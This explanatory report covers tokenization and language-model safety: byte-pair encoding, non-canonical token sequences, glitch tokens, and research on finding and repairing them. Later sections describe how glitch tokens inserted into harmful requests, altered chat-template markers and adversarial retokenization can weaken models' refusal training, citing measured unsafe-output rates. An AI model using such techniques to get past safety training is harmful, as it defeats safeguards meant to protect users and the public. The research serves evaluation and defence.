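# Tokenization as a Hidden Variable in Language Model Safety and Its Evaluation

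## How text becomes tokens, and where safety training comes in

Tokenization splits text into tokens, the units a language model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Models such as GPT, Claude and Llama each have a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, in which every token has a whole number as its ID. A program called the tokenizer splits the text and looks up the ID of each token, and the model works on the resulting sequence of IDs. The tokenizer also converts the IDs the model produces back into text.

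Tokenization matters for safety because developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that training, like all language model training, uses token sequences rather than text. A model can malfunction on certain tokens in its vocabulary, known as glitch tokens. It can also refuse a request when the text is split into tokens one way but answer it when the same text is split another way. Tokenization matters for evaluation too, because many scores depend on token counts, and the same sentence can need several times as many tokens in Amharic as in English.

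### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not properly translate words outside them. BPE lets a system build a rare word from smaller, frequent pieces.

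A developer trains the tokenizer on a body of text. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a chapter of an online course, uses a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The table shows the first three merges and their effect on "hugs", with a dot at each token border.

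| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "hugs" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | | h·u·g·s |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug·s |

If training stops here, the vocabulary has ten entries: seven letters and three merged tokens. To tokenize a new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug", which the corpus does not contain, becomes b·ug.

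Real tokenizers differ from the toy mainly in scale. GPT-2 had 50,257 vocabulary entries in 2019 and Gemma 3 had 262,145 in 2025, according to *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026). Many start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can represent any character in any script. They also usually split the text at spaces before merging, and no merge crosses a split. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space to the word that follows it, so it treats "cat" at the start of a text and " cat" in the middle of a sentence as different strings.

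The tokenizer splits text by merge order, regardless of word structure or the length of the pieces, so the result may not look sensible to a reader of English. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T·hing although Th and ing are both in its vocabulary (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer always produces the same sequence for the same text. But the vocabulary allows others. Between the n letters of a word lie n − 1 gaps, and at each gap one can cut or not cut, which gives at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the word. For "penguin", with seven letters, that is 2⁶ = 64. The true number is smaller, because a division counts only if every piece is a vocabulary entry. In the toy vocabulary above, "hugs" has a ceiling of eight divisions and only three real ones: hug·s, h·ug·s and h·u·g·s. The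 tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 turns "penguin" into p·enguin, and Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, give peng·uin as an equally valid alternative. (For scripts whose characters take several bytes, n counts bytes, since a token border can fall inside a character.)

The number of possible tokenizations of a text grows rapidly with its length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the abstract of their paper *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under the Llama 2 vocabulary.

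Let x be a text and T(x) the set of all token sequences t = (t₁, …, tₖ) that spell exactly x. The canonical tokenization, t_c(x), is the sequence in T(x) that the tokenizer itself produces, and every other sequence in the set is non-canonical. Retokenization means replacing one sequence in T(x) with another. A sequence is canonical if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives the same sequence. For example, h·ug·s spells "hugs", which the tokenizer encodes as hug·s, so h·ug·s is non-canonical. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measure distance from the canonical sequence by the number of added tokens, which they call depth, so h·ug·s has depth 1 and h·u·g·s has depth 2.

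A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and the product of these predictions is P(t). The probability of a text is therefore a sum:

P(x) = Σ P(t), over all t in T(x)

The sum has three terms for "hugs", but nobody can compute it exactly for a paragraph. Geh, Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard, which means no efficient method for solving it is known. In practice, almost everyone treats P(t_c(x)) alone as the probability of the text.

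This shortcut is usually harmless. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum by sampling and found that the shortcut changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. But there are exceptions, such as the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", for which Geh and colleagues found 99.5% of the probability on Hyp·no·patu·rist and only 0.04% on the canonical Hyp·nop·atu·rist. So the most probable tokenization under a model can differ from the canonical one, though the two nearly always match.

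### What a model sees in training

Developers settle on a tokenizer before they train the model. According to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), they tend to pick it by a few heuristics and rarely revisit the choice. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) describes reusing an existing tokenizer as the default in many projects, even where its training text fits the new purpose badly. The Allen Institute for AI took the vocabulary of its OLMo 2 models from the tokenizer that OpenAI had made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A reused vocabulary reflects the word frequencies of the data it was built from, so an entry that was common there may hardly occur in the new model's training text, and the model then learns little about it.

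Companies also change tokenizers between versions of a model. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors use a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.8 has no public tokenizer. Users of a hosted model normally send text and the provider tokenizes it, so controlled experiments with non-canonical sequences mostly use models with downloadable weights.

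The model itself is trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This phase normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to requests, and continues with methods that reward better answers over worse ones.

In a standard pipeline, all text for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning passes through the tokenizer, so the model is trained only on canonical sequences. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* that a non-canonical sequence has probability zero in the distribution the training data come from, so what should follow it is undefined. More data of the same kind would not define it. A model's behavior after such a sequence therefore comes from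 generalizing from other cases.

Training can sometimes include non-canonical sequences. Some developers drop merges at random during training so that the model sees the same word split in different ways. Post-training on the model's own output can also introduce non-canonical sequences, because a model picks its output token by token and nothing forces the result to be canonical. Geh, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of non-canonical output grows with the length of the generated text, and that most of it is code or text in languages other than English.

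Models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Developers train the model on examples of such requests paired with refusals, and later reward refusals over compliant replies. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. The gap was wider for the earlier OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, for which *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4.575 trillion and 1.6 billion. Only part of the post-training data is for safety. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, lists safety as one of seven skills, alongside knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

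Even a little training data after pretraining can change a model's safety a lot. *Tulu 3* compares three assistants that different teams built from the same pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, so they share essentially the same tokenizer. On an average of six safety tests, Meta's own version scored 86.8, the Tülu version 86.7 and Hermes 3, from the company Nous Research, 65.8. Because pretraining was identical, the 21-point difference must come from what was done afterwards. The Tülu version already scored 87.7 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and its score changed only slightly in the two later stages. Most of its safety performance therefore seems to come from that imitation.

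Pretraining has some bearing on safety. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company removed harmful material, especially hazardous biology knowledge, from the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. This kind of filtering limits what a model knows but does not teach it to refuse requests.

### Special tokens and the chat template

Developers add some vocabulary entries by hand instead of learning them through merges. These special tokens mark structure, and ordinary text does not produce them. GPT-2 had only one, which marked the end of a document. Assistants need more because the model reads a conversation between several speakers as one long sequence. A chat template wraps each message in fixed text and special tokens. Each turn usually contains an opening marker, the speaker's role (user or assistant), the message, and a closing marker.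 After the user's last message, the template opens a turn for the assistant, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer adds special tokens for its own chat format to the GPT-4o tokenizer, for a total of 201,088 entries.

The template matters for safety because models learn to refuse from examples that all have the same markers in the same places. If a test omits a marker or adds a stray space next to one, the model receives a sequence that its refusal training did not contain, even though the conversation looks normal to a person.

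### How researchers test refusal

A refusal test consists of a list of harmful requests, a model, and a judge. The model responds to each request, often several times because its output varies at random, and the judge decides whether each response is an answer or a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answered. If a judge counts 30 answers to 200 requests, the rate is 15%. Researchers also use the term for plain requests with no attack in them, and that rate is the baseline.

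Measured attack success rates depend heavily on who or what judges the replies. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most studies use another language model. Geh and colleagues note that model judges are known to often miss replies that contain no refusal but don't properly answer the request. This is a serious problem for studies of tokenization, because unusual token sequences can make a model misread the request and reply about something else. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker, but a judge that only looks for apologetic phrases would count it as a success. Geh and colleagues chose StrongREJECT, which scores each response from 0 to 1 and gives high scores only to relevant, accurate answers to the harmful request. The average of these scores should not be read as an attack success rate, since an average of 0.3 can mean that three responses in ten were fully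 harmful or that all ten were somewhat harmful.

### Fertility

Languages differ greatly in how finely tokenizers cut them. The usual measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, on professional translations of the same sentences. With the tokenizer that Somide lists for GPT-5, fertility is 1.22 for English, 1.87 for Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script. Fertility differs because merges go to sequences that are frequent in the tokenizer's training text, and languages with little text on the web get few merges.

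Fertility depends on both the language and the tokenizer. Amharic's fertility is 7.36 times that of English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but 2.47 times with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, which has a larger vocabulary that covers the Amharic script much better.

Comparisons between languages still need care. Somide treats the ratio of two fertilities as a measure of how many more tokens speakers of one language need to express the same meaning. That is exact only if both translations have the same number of words, and a language like Zulu can say in one word what takes several in English. Gubler goes further and calls fertility values from different languages incommensurable, because what counts as a word changes. For Thai and Chinese, which do not put spaces between words, *Tokka-Bench* counts characters instead, which gives Gemma 3 a "fertility" of 0.37 for Thai. A gap as wide as the one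 between English and Amharic is meaningful despite Gubler's warning, but small differences in fertility are weak evidence.

### Cause, intermediate step or artefact

When a model's results differ on two inputs with different tokens, tokenization can have three distinct roles, and each calls for a different response.

Tokenization can cause a model's behaviour. The test is to change the tokens, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. Retokenization does this almost perfectly because the text stays identical byte for byte. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still understand much of the retokenized text, and experiments of this kind have also found that models refuse less. One can also vary the tokenizer before training. Lesci and colleagues (2025), cited by Meister, showed causally that including a fragment in the vocabulary can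 raise the probability of the corresponding string up to 17 times, compared with spelling it as two tokens. The effect of changing the tokenizer can also be small. When the OLMo team trained one small model with its old tokenizer and another with its new one, the average on a group of benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 60.6. The tokenizer alone may not explain even this gain. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, and since a larger vocabulary tends to fit more text into each token, the second model probably trained on more text.

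Tokenization can also be an intermediate step between some other cause and the model's behaviour. When text in a language is scarce, the tokenizer cuts the language into small pieces, and the model also gets little practice in it. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests in that language, the cause may be the tokenization, the lack of practice, or both. A better tokenizer would fix only the part caused by tokenization. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to separate the two. For each of 30 languages, the study finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with its role as an assistant, and compares it with the English one. The more tokens per character a language needs (its fertility), the less its direction resembles the English one (a rank correlation of −0.875). But a language's share of the web collection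 Common Crawl still predicts the resemblance after controlling for fertility (p = 0.002), so fertility does not explain the whole difference. It is unclear how much fertility does explain, because it is correlated with web share.

Tokenization can also distort a measurement even when the model's behaviour is the same. Two models may predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 40 bits. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the models score 4 and 2 bits per token, and the second looks twice as good. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Length limits can also distort results. At the fertilities above, a cap of 256 tokens per response leaves room for about 210 words of English but fewer than 30 of Amharic, so a judge may mark an Amharic answer as useless merely because it is cut off. The study of assistant directions acknowledges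 that its results may have a similar problem. It averages activations over all tokens of a text, and an average over many fragments with little meaning of their own could be smaller and less like the English average, even if the model played the assistant equally well in both languages.

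## Glitch tokens, from the first discovery to repairs in current models

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) was the first work to describe glitch tokens, which it reported in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model asked to repeat such a token may answer with an unrelated word or insult the user. Researchers have since explained the most extreme cases, but they disagree widely about how many glitch tokens a model has.

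### The discovery in GPT-2 and GPT-3

A model maps each token ID to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They expected to find a typical member but kept finding the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

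When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". For a more controlled test, they gave an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, twelve wordings of the request at temperature 0. The model often evaded the request ("I can't hear you."). In other cases it spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter or produced a different odd token. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." Some answers changed from one run to the next, although temperature 0 should always give the same answer to the same prompt.

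Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the whole vocabulary through the GPT-3 model and checked the failures again with ChatGPT, which left 374 tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused group consists largely of word fragments. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It evidently matched each fragment to the word it belonged to and completed it, which is a different fault from answering "distribute".

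The weird strings came from obscure parts of the web. SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit user who posted heavily in r/counting, a forum where members count upwards together. Other strings came from the log files of computer games, the code behind online shops and a Japanese mobile game. A later post, *A new class of glitch tokens*, identified a source for almost all of the strings. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that such text was common in the web pages OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, so the strings were given their own vocabulary entries. OpenAI then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which may have excluded most of this material. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but its older GPT-3 models still gave strange answers.

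### Why an untrained embedding gives erratic output

A model stores its input embeddings in a table with one row per token, and passes the row for each token in the input to its layers. It learns a token's meaning and spelling only from training text that contains the token, or the same string encoded as other tokens.

Before training, the rows hold small random numbers. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more probable, but it can improve a row only if that row's token is in the input. The row of a token that never occurs therefore keeps its starting values, unless the developer uses weight decay, as many do. Weight decay shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the row drifts towards zero. In both cases, the row carries no information about the token's string.

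The later layers have learned to process trained rows, but training has not determined what they do with an untrained one. The output then depends on the rest of the prompt and on accidental properties of the weights. If a user asks the model to repeat a string and the model detects nothing recognizable in its place, "I can't hear you" is a plausible continuation. Untrained rows also tend to resemble one another, which may be why GPT-3 confused the glitch tokens with each other. An untrained row can also leave several continuations with almost the same score, so that tiny rounding errors decide between them. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that this was why answers changed at temperature 0.

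A further problem arises when the model has to write the token. To choose its next token, the model computes an internal vector h and gives each token i a score, the product eᵢ · h, where eᵢ is the token's row in a table of output embeddings. It then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the row by

Δeᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

Here η is a small constant, and yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes the token's row a little along −h, away from the vectors the model produces. Eventually the token's score is so low that the model almost never writes it. The model could still spell the string with smaller tokens, but it has not learned which letters the token's ID stands for.

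Some models, including GPT-2, use a single table for input and output, so the same push also changes the token's input embedding.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to find under-trained tokens automatically. They first set aside entries that they could not test with a normal prompt, such as tokens that contain only part of a character. They then computed an indicator for each remaining token. For models with separate tables, the indicator is the length of the input row, since weight decay leaves untrained rows close to zero. For models with one shared table, they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused into a reference vector u and calculated the cosine distance

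Cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means that the row points in the same direction as the unused rows, as expected if training has only pushed it away from h.

The indicator ranks the tokens but does not show that the model fails on them. Land and Bartolo therefore tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

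They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, a model whose training-data token counts they could obtain. The indicators closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 met the criterion, and the 2% shortlist had already included about 92% of these.

In the models tested, confirmed glitch tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The share depended heavily on whether the developer had reused someone else's tokenizer.

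| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from the model's own training data | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | reused from GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, with added entries | 2,450 / 2,966 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the most informative pair because they share a tokenizer but differ in training data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" also fits the pattern, since Land and Bartolo confirmed it as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The Qwen figure is probably too low. The method tests only 2% of the vocabulary, and 83% of the tested tokens failed, so more glitch tokens probably fall below the cut-off.

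Under-trained tokens also have sources other than a mismatch in data. BPE keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge, so " TheNitrome" stays in GPT-2's vocabulary even though the tokenizer nearly always merges it into " TheNitromeFan". A single document can also create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for programming, to one file that demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java.

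The weights of closed models are not public, but if a closed model shares its tokenizer with an open one, researchers can test it on candidate glitch tokens found in the open model. Land and Bartolo did this and found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates. Some candidates from Claude 2's published tokenizer also caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to have a new tokenizer.

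### How the definition changes the count

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) defined glitch tokens by behaviour alone. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length in characters, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across three tokenizers. Their search tool, GlitchHunter, saves time by looking for clusters of such tokens among the embeddings. On eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by this definition, and it found 63.20% of all the glitch tokens in those models.

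Li and colleagues sorted the glitch tokens into five types: joined words, meaningless letter strings, strings without letters, mixtures of letters and other characters, and strings with characters outside the basic English set. The mix depends on the tokenizer. For GPT-4, 47.59% of the tokens contained no letters, while for the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models, 45.60% contained characters such as é. They also sorted the failures into misspellings, statements that the model could not do the task, unrelated output, repetition of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common failure in the repetition task.

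Much of this collection has little to do with under-training. One example is "wurden", a common German word that a Llama 2 model repeated as "werden". Another, classed as incapacity, is GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, which is a refusal and not a defect in the token. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens make up 2–3% of the text in three widely used collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common in ordinary text are unlikely to be rare in training. The two Llama 2 chat models shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although they have the same tokenizer and training data. If rarity in training were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger.

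Three studies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show how much the count of glitch tokens can vary. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked the model to repeat each token, using a single prompt. The figure for Li and colleagues is calculated from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and the share it missed.

| Study | Criterion | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
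| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% on every repetition prompt, among the 2% most suspicious tokens | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | Failure at repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure at repetition | 6,425 | 20% |

Zhang and colleagues used only one of the three tasks and still counted almost three times as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues made the task easier by giving the model worked examples and writing the beginning of its answer.

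Tang, Qi and colleagues made the newest large count in *GlitchPatch* (2026), testing every vocabulary entry of ten models. They used GlitchQuiz, a set of repetition, spelling and length tasks from their earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). They class a token as a glitch token if the model fails on it even once. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 entries, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B on 29,451, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556, or 0.43%, for the earlier Llama 3 8B.

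Tang and colleagues also break their counts down by task. The table compares two Llama models of different sizes and lists each token under the first task it failed.

| First failure | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |
| Total | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% |

These models share a tokenizer and a model family, so a token that is rare in one model's training data should be rare in the other's. Failures caused by under-training should therefore be similar in both, apart from what the larger model can learn from a few occurrences. Failures caused by a lack of skill should drop in the larger model. Repetition failures drop least and pure length failures drop most, which suggests that many pure length failures reflect weak letter counting.

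Tang and colleagues argue that length failures are largely specific to the token, since at least 80% of the tokens in each vocabulary pass the length task. This shows that the models can often count letters, but it doesn't show that untrained embeddings cause the failures. Long strings are harder to count, and a model can use a word correctly without being able to count its letters.

The repetition failures alone are 21 times as numerous as the tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. GlitchQuiz requires an exact match, so a model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails. Land and Bartolo count a token only if the model is almost incapable of producing it, and they exclude incomplete characters, which Tang and colleagues include. A glitch rate of 17% therefore means that the model made an error on 17% of its vocabulary in at least one task, not that 17% of the embeddings are untrained.

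### Repairing a token without changing the model

Smaller tokens can nearly always spell the same string as a glitch token, and models often understand such non-canonical sequences. This suggests a simple repair, which is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token so that the tokenizer leaves the string as smaller tokens.

Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 36.82% of Llama's glitch tokens and 40.73% of Qwen's, but also damaged normal tokens, because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen's vocabulary, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails on it. For Llama, the deletion repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, so the glitch rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.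 Qwen's rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Deleting further merges did even more damage and had no consistent effect on the share of repaired tokens.

GlitchPatch runs after the unmodified tokenizer and replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. It doesn't change the merges, so "Infrastructure" keeps its own token.

The program finds the replacements in advance. For each glitch token g, it searches the vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens, uses a quick estimate to select up to eight candidates, and tests them in full prompts. Each candidate p must pass three basic checks. It then receives a score based on twelve other prompts:

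U(g, p) = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of prompts on which p repairs a failure, and N_reg is the number on which it causes a new one. m₊ is the number of prompts the original token passed, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original passes four prompts, and a candidate adds two tokens, repairs six failures and causes none. Its score is 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also fails one of the four prompts the original passed, the score falls to −0.005. The program takes the candidate with the highest score above 0.05 and keeps it only if it passes four more prompts.

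On average across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced the glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The final test used different wordings from the search, so the program had not simply selected replacements that suited the test prompts. Tang and colleagues repaired far fewer glitch tokens without the search. When they replaced each one with the two pieces from its last merge, again without changing other tokens, they repaired 38–44% on three models.

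This is good evidence that the token, not the string, causes most of these failures, since the text stays the same. Part of the gain may come from easier letter counting, because smaller pieces reveal more about a word's length. But the average repair rate is still 82.24% for the tokens that fail the repetition task. The repair also lowers the model's loss on the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8%.

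Tang and colleagues report that no normal token got worse, but this follows from the design, because a normal token on its own reaches the model unchanged. In a better test of side effects, they asked three models questions about ordinary words next to a repaired token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Other repairs change the model itself. GlitchProber adjusts activations, the intermediate values inside the network, while the model processes a glitch token. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average, but Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.453 to 0.417. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, edits the embeddings of glitch tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small trained component that becomes active when a glitch token appears. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues,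 GlitchProber repaired 24.63% of glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58.39% and GlitchCleaner 70.73%.

How much a repair matters depends on the text. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases across the ten models and changed the result in seven of them. On tasks that Tang and colleagues built around a glitch token, such as copying a sentence that contains it, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

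### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one online post for each model. These posts are much weaker evidence than the team's own tests on open models.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a short phrase of ordinary words that announces more text and then stops makes Claude Opus 5 reply strangely. The suggested explanation is that Claude continues the user's message as if it were incomplete, as a model does before it is trained as an assistant. *What Claude Saw Below* describes the same behaviour and also attributes it to a prompt that implies more text is coming. The blog *Austin's Nerdy Things* reports sending the model a row of punctuation 649 times, after another user had suggested that it makes Claude treat the user's turn as unfinished. If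 these explanations are right, the problem is in how the model recognizes the end of a message rather than in any single vocabulary entry.

For GPT-6, the citation is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an "infinite token repetition loop". Glitch tokens can cause such loops, but so can many other things. For GPT-5, the citation is Lennart Finke's 2025 post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. It is the most relevant of the three because open weights can reveal which tokens have poorly trained embeddings, and those tokens can then be tried on a closed model with a similar vocabulary.

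### Do glitch tokens make models less safe?

There is strong evidence that glitch tokens make output unreliable. Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested each token in three tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence and completing a piece of code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. Such errors could matter when an AI agent has to copy a file name or a database field exactly.

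There is much less evidence of abusive output. Rumbelow and Watkins collected several insults from a GPT-3 model. Li and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens can trigger toxic content, but their only example is an insult from another early OpenAI model, prompted by a string much like one Rumbelow and Watkins had already reported. Neither study measured how often glitch tokens trigger abusive output. An insult in reply to a harmless request also does not show whether the model would refuse a harmful one.

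Several papers claim that glitch tokens weaken refusal. Land and Bartolo mention the possibility, citing other work, but did not test it. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. To test GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues put randomly drawn glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another language model judge the replies. The average rate of unsafe output fell from 23.4% to 6.1% after the repair.

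The repair leaves the text unchanged, so this drop must come from the tokens. But Tang and colleagues report no results for the same requests without a glitch token, so we cannot tell how much the glitch tokens raised the rate.

Their comparison of repairs raises another difficulty. The table shows averages for the three models in the safety test.

| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe output |
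|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 59.5% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73.3% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 86.7% | 6.1% |

GlitchCleaner repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit but leaves almost twice as much unsafe output. If models refused less because they could not read the token, the method that repaired more tokens should also have restored more refusals. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly. Restoring refusal therefore seems at least partly separate from restoring the ability to repeat, spell and count.

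The two papers also report different rates before repair, 96.36% and 23.4%, although the GlitchPatch test follows the earlier paper's method. GlitchPatch draws its tokens at random from all those detected, including many on which the model only miscounts letters. The higher figure may come from more effective tokens or a different way of using them, so it is not a reliable estimate of a typical glitch token's effect.

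*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers. Under-trained embeddings cannot easily explain this, because a different tokenizer will usually split the same string into different tokens, which may be well trained. In those models, the unusual text itself may weaken refusal.

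## The same text in different tokens: what models still understand and what they stop refusing

GlitchPatch works because a model can usually read a string even when it is split into tokens that its tokenizer would not have chosen. Zheng and colleagues measured how well models do this when the whole prompt is split in this non-canonical way. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests that are split this way.

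### How much models understand

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the same prompts in canonical tokens, in a random tokenization and in character-level tokenization, where each character is its own token. They drew the random tokenization with equal probability from all tokenizations that split the canonical tokens into smaller pieces. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept with the other two tokenizations.

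| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make weak results look better than they are, because they include what a model would score by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4 to 36.4 with character-level tokens. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing among four answers gives about 25 points. Above that level it kept 11.4 of 60.4 points, or 19%, so it lost most of its ability to answer these questions. Qwen fell only from 94.4 to 90.8, so guessing does not explain its tolerance of character-level tokens.

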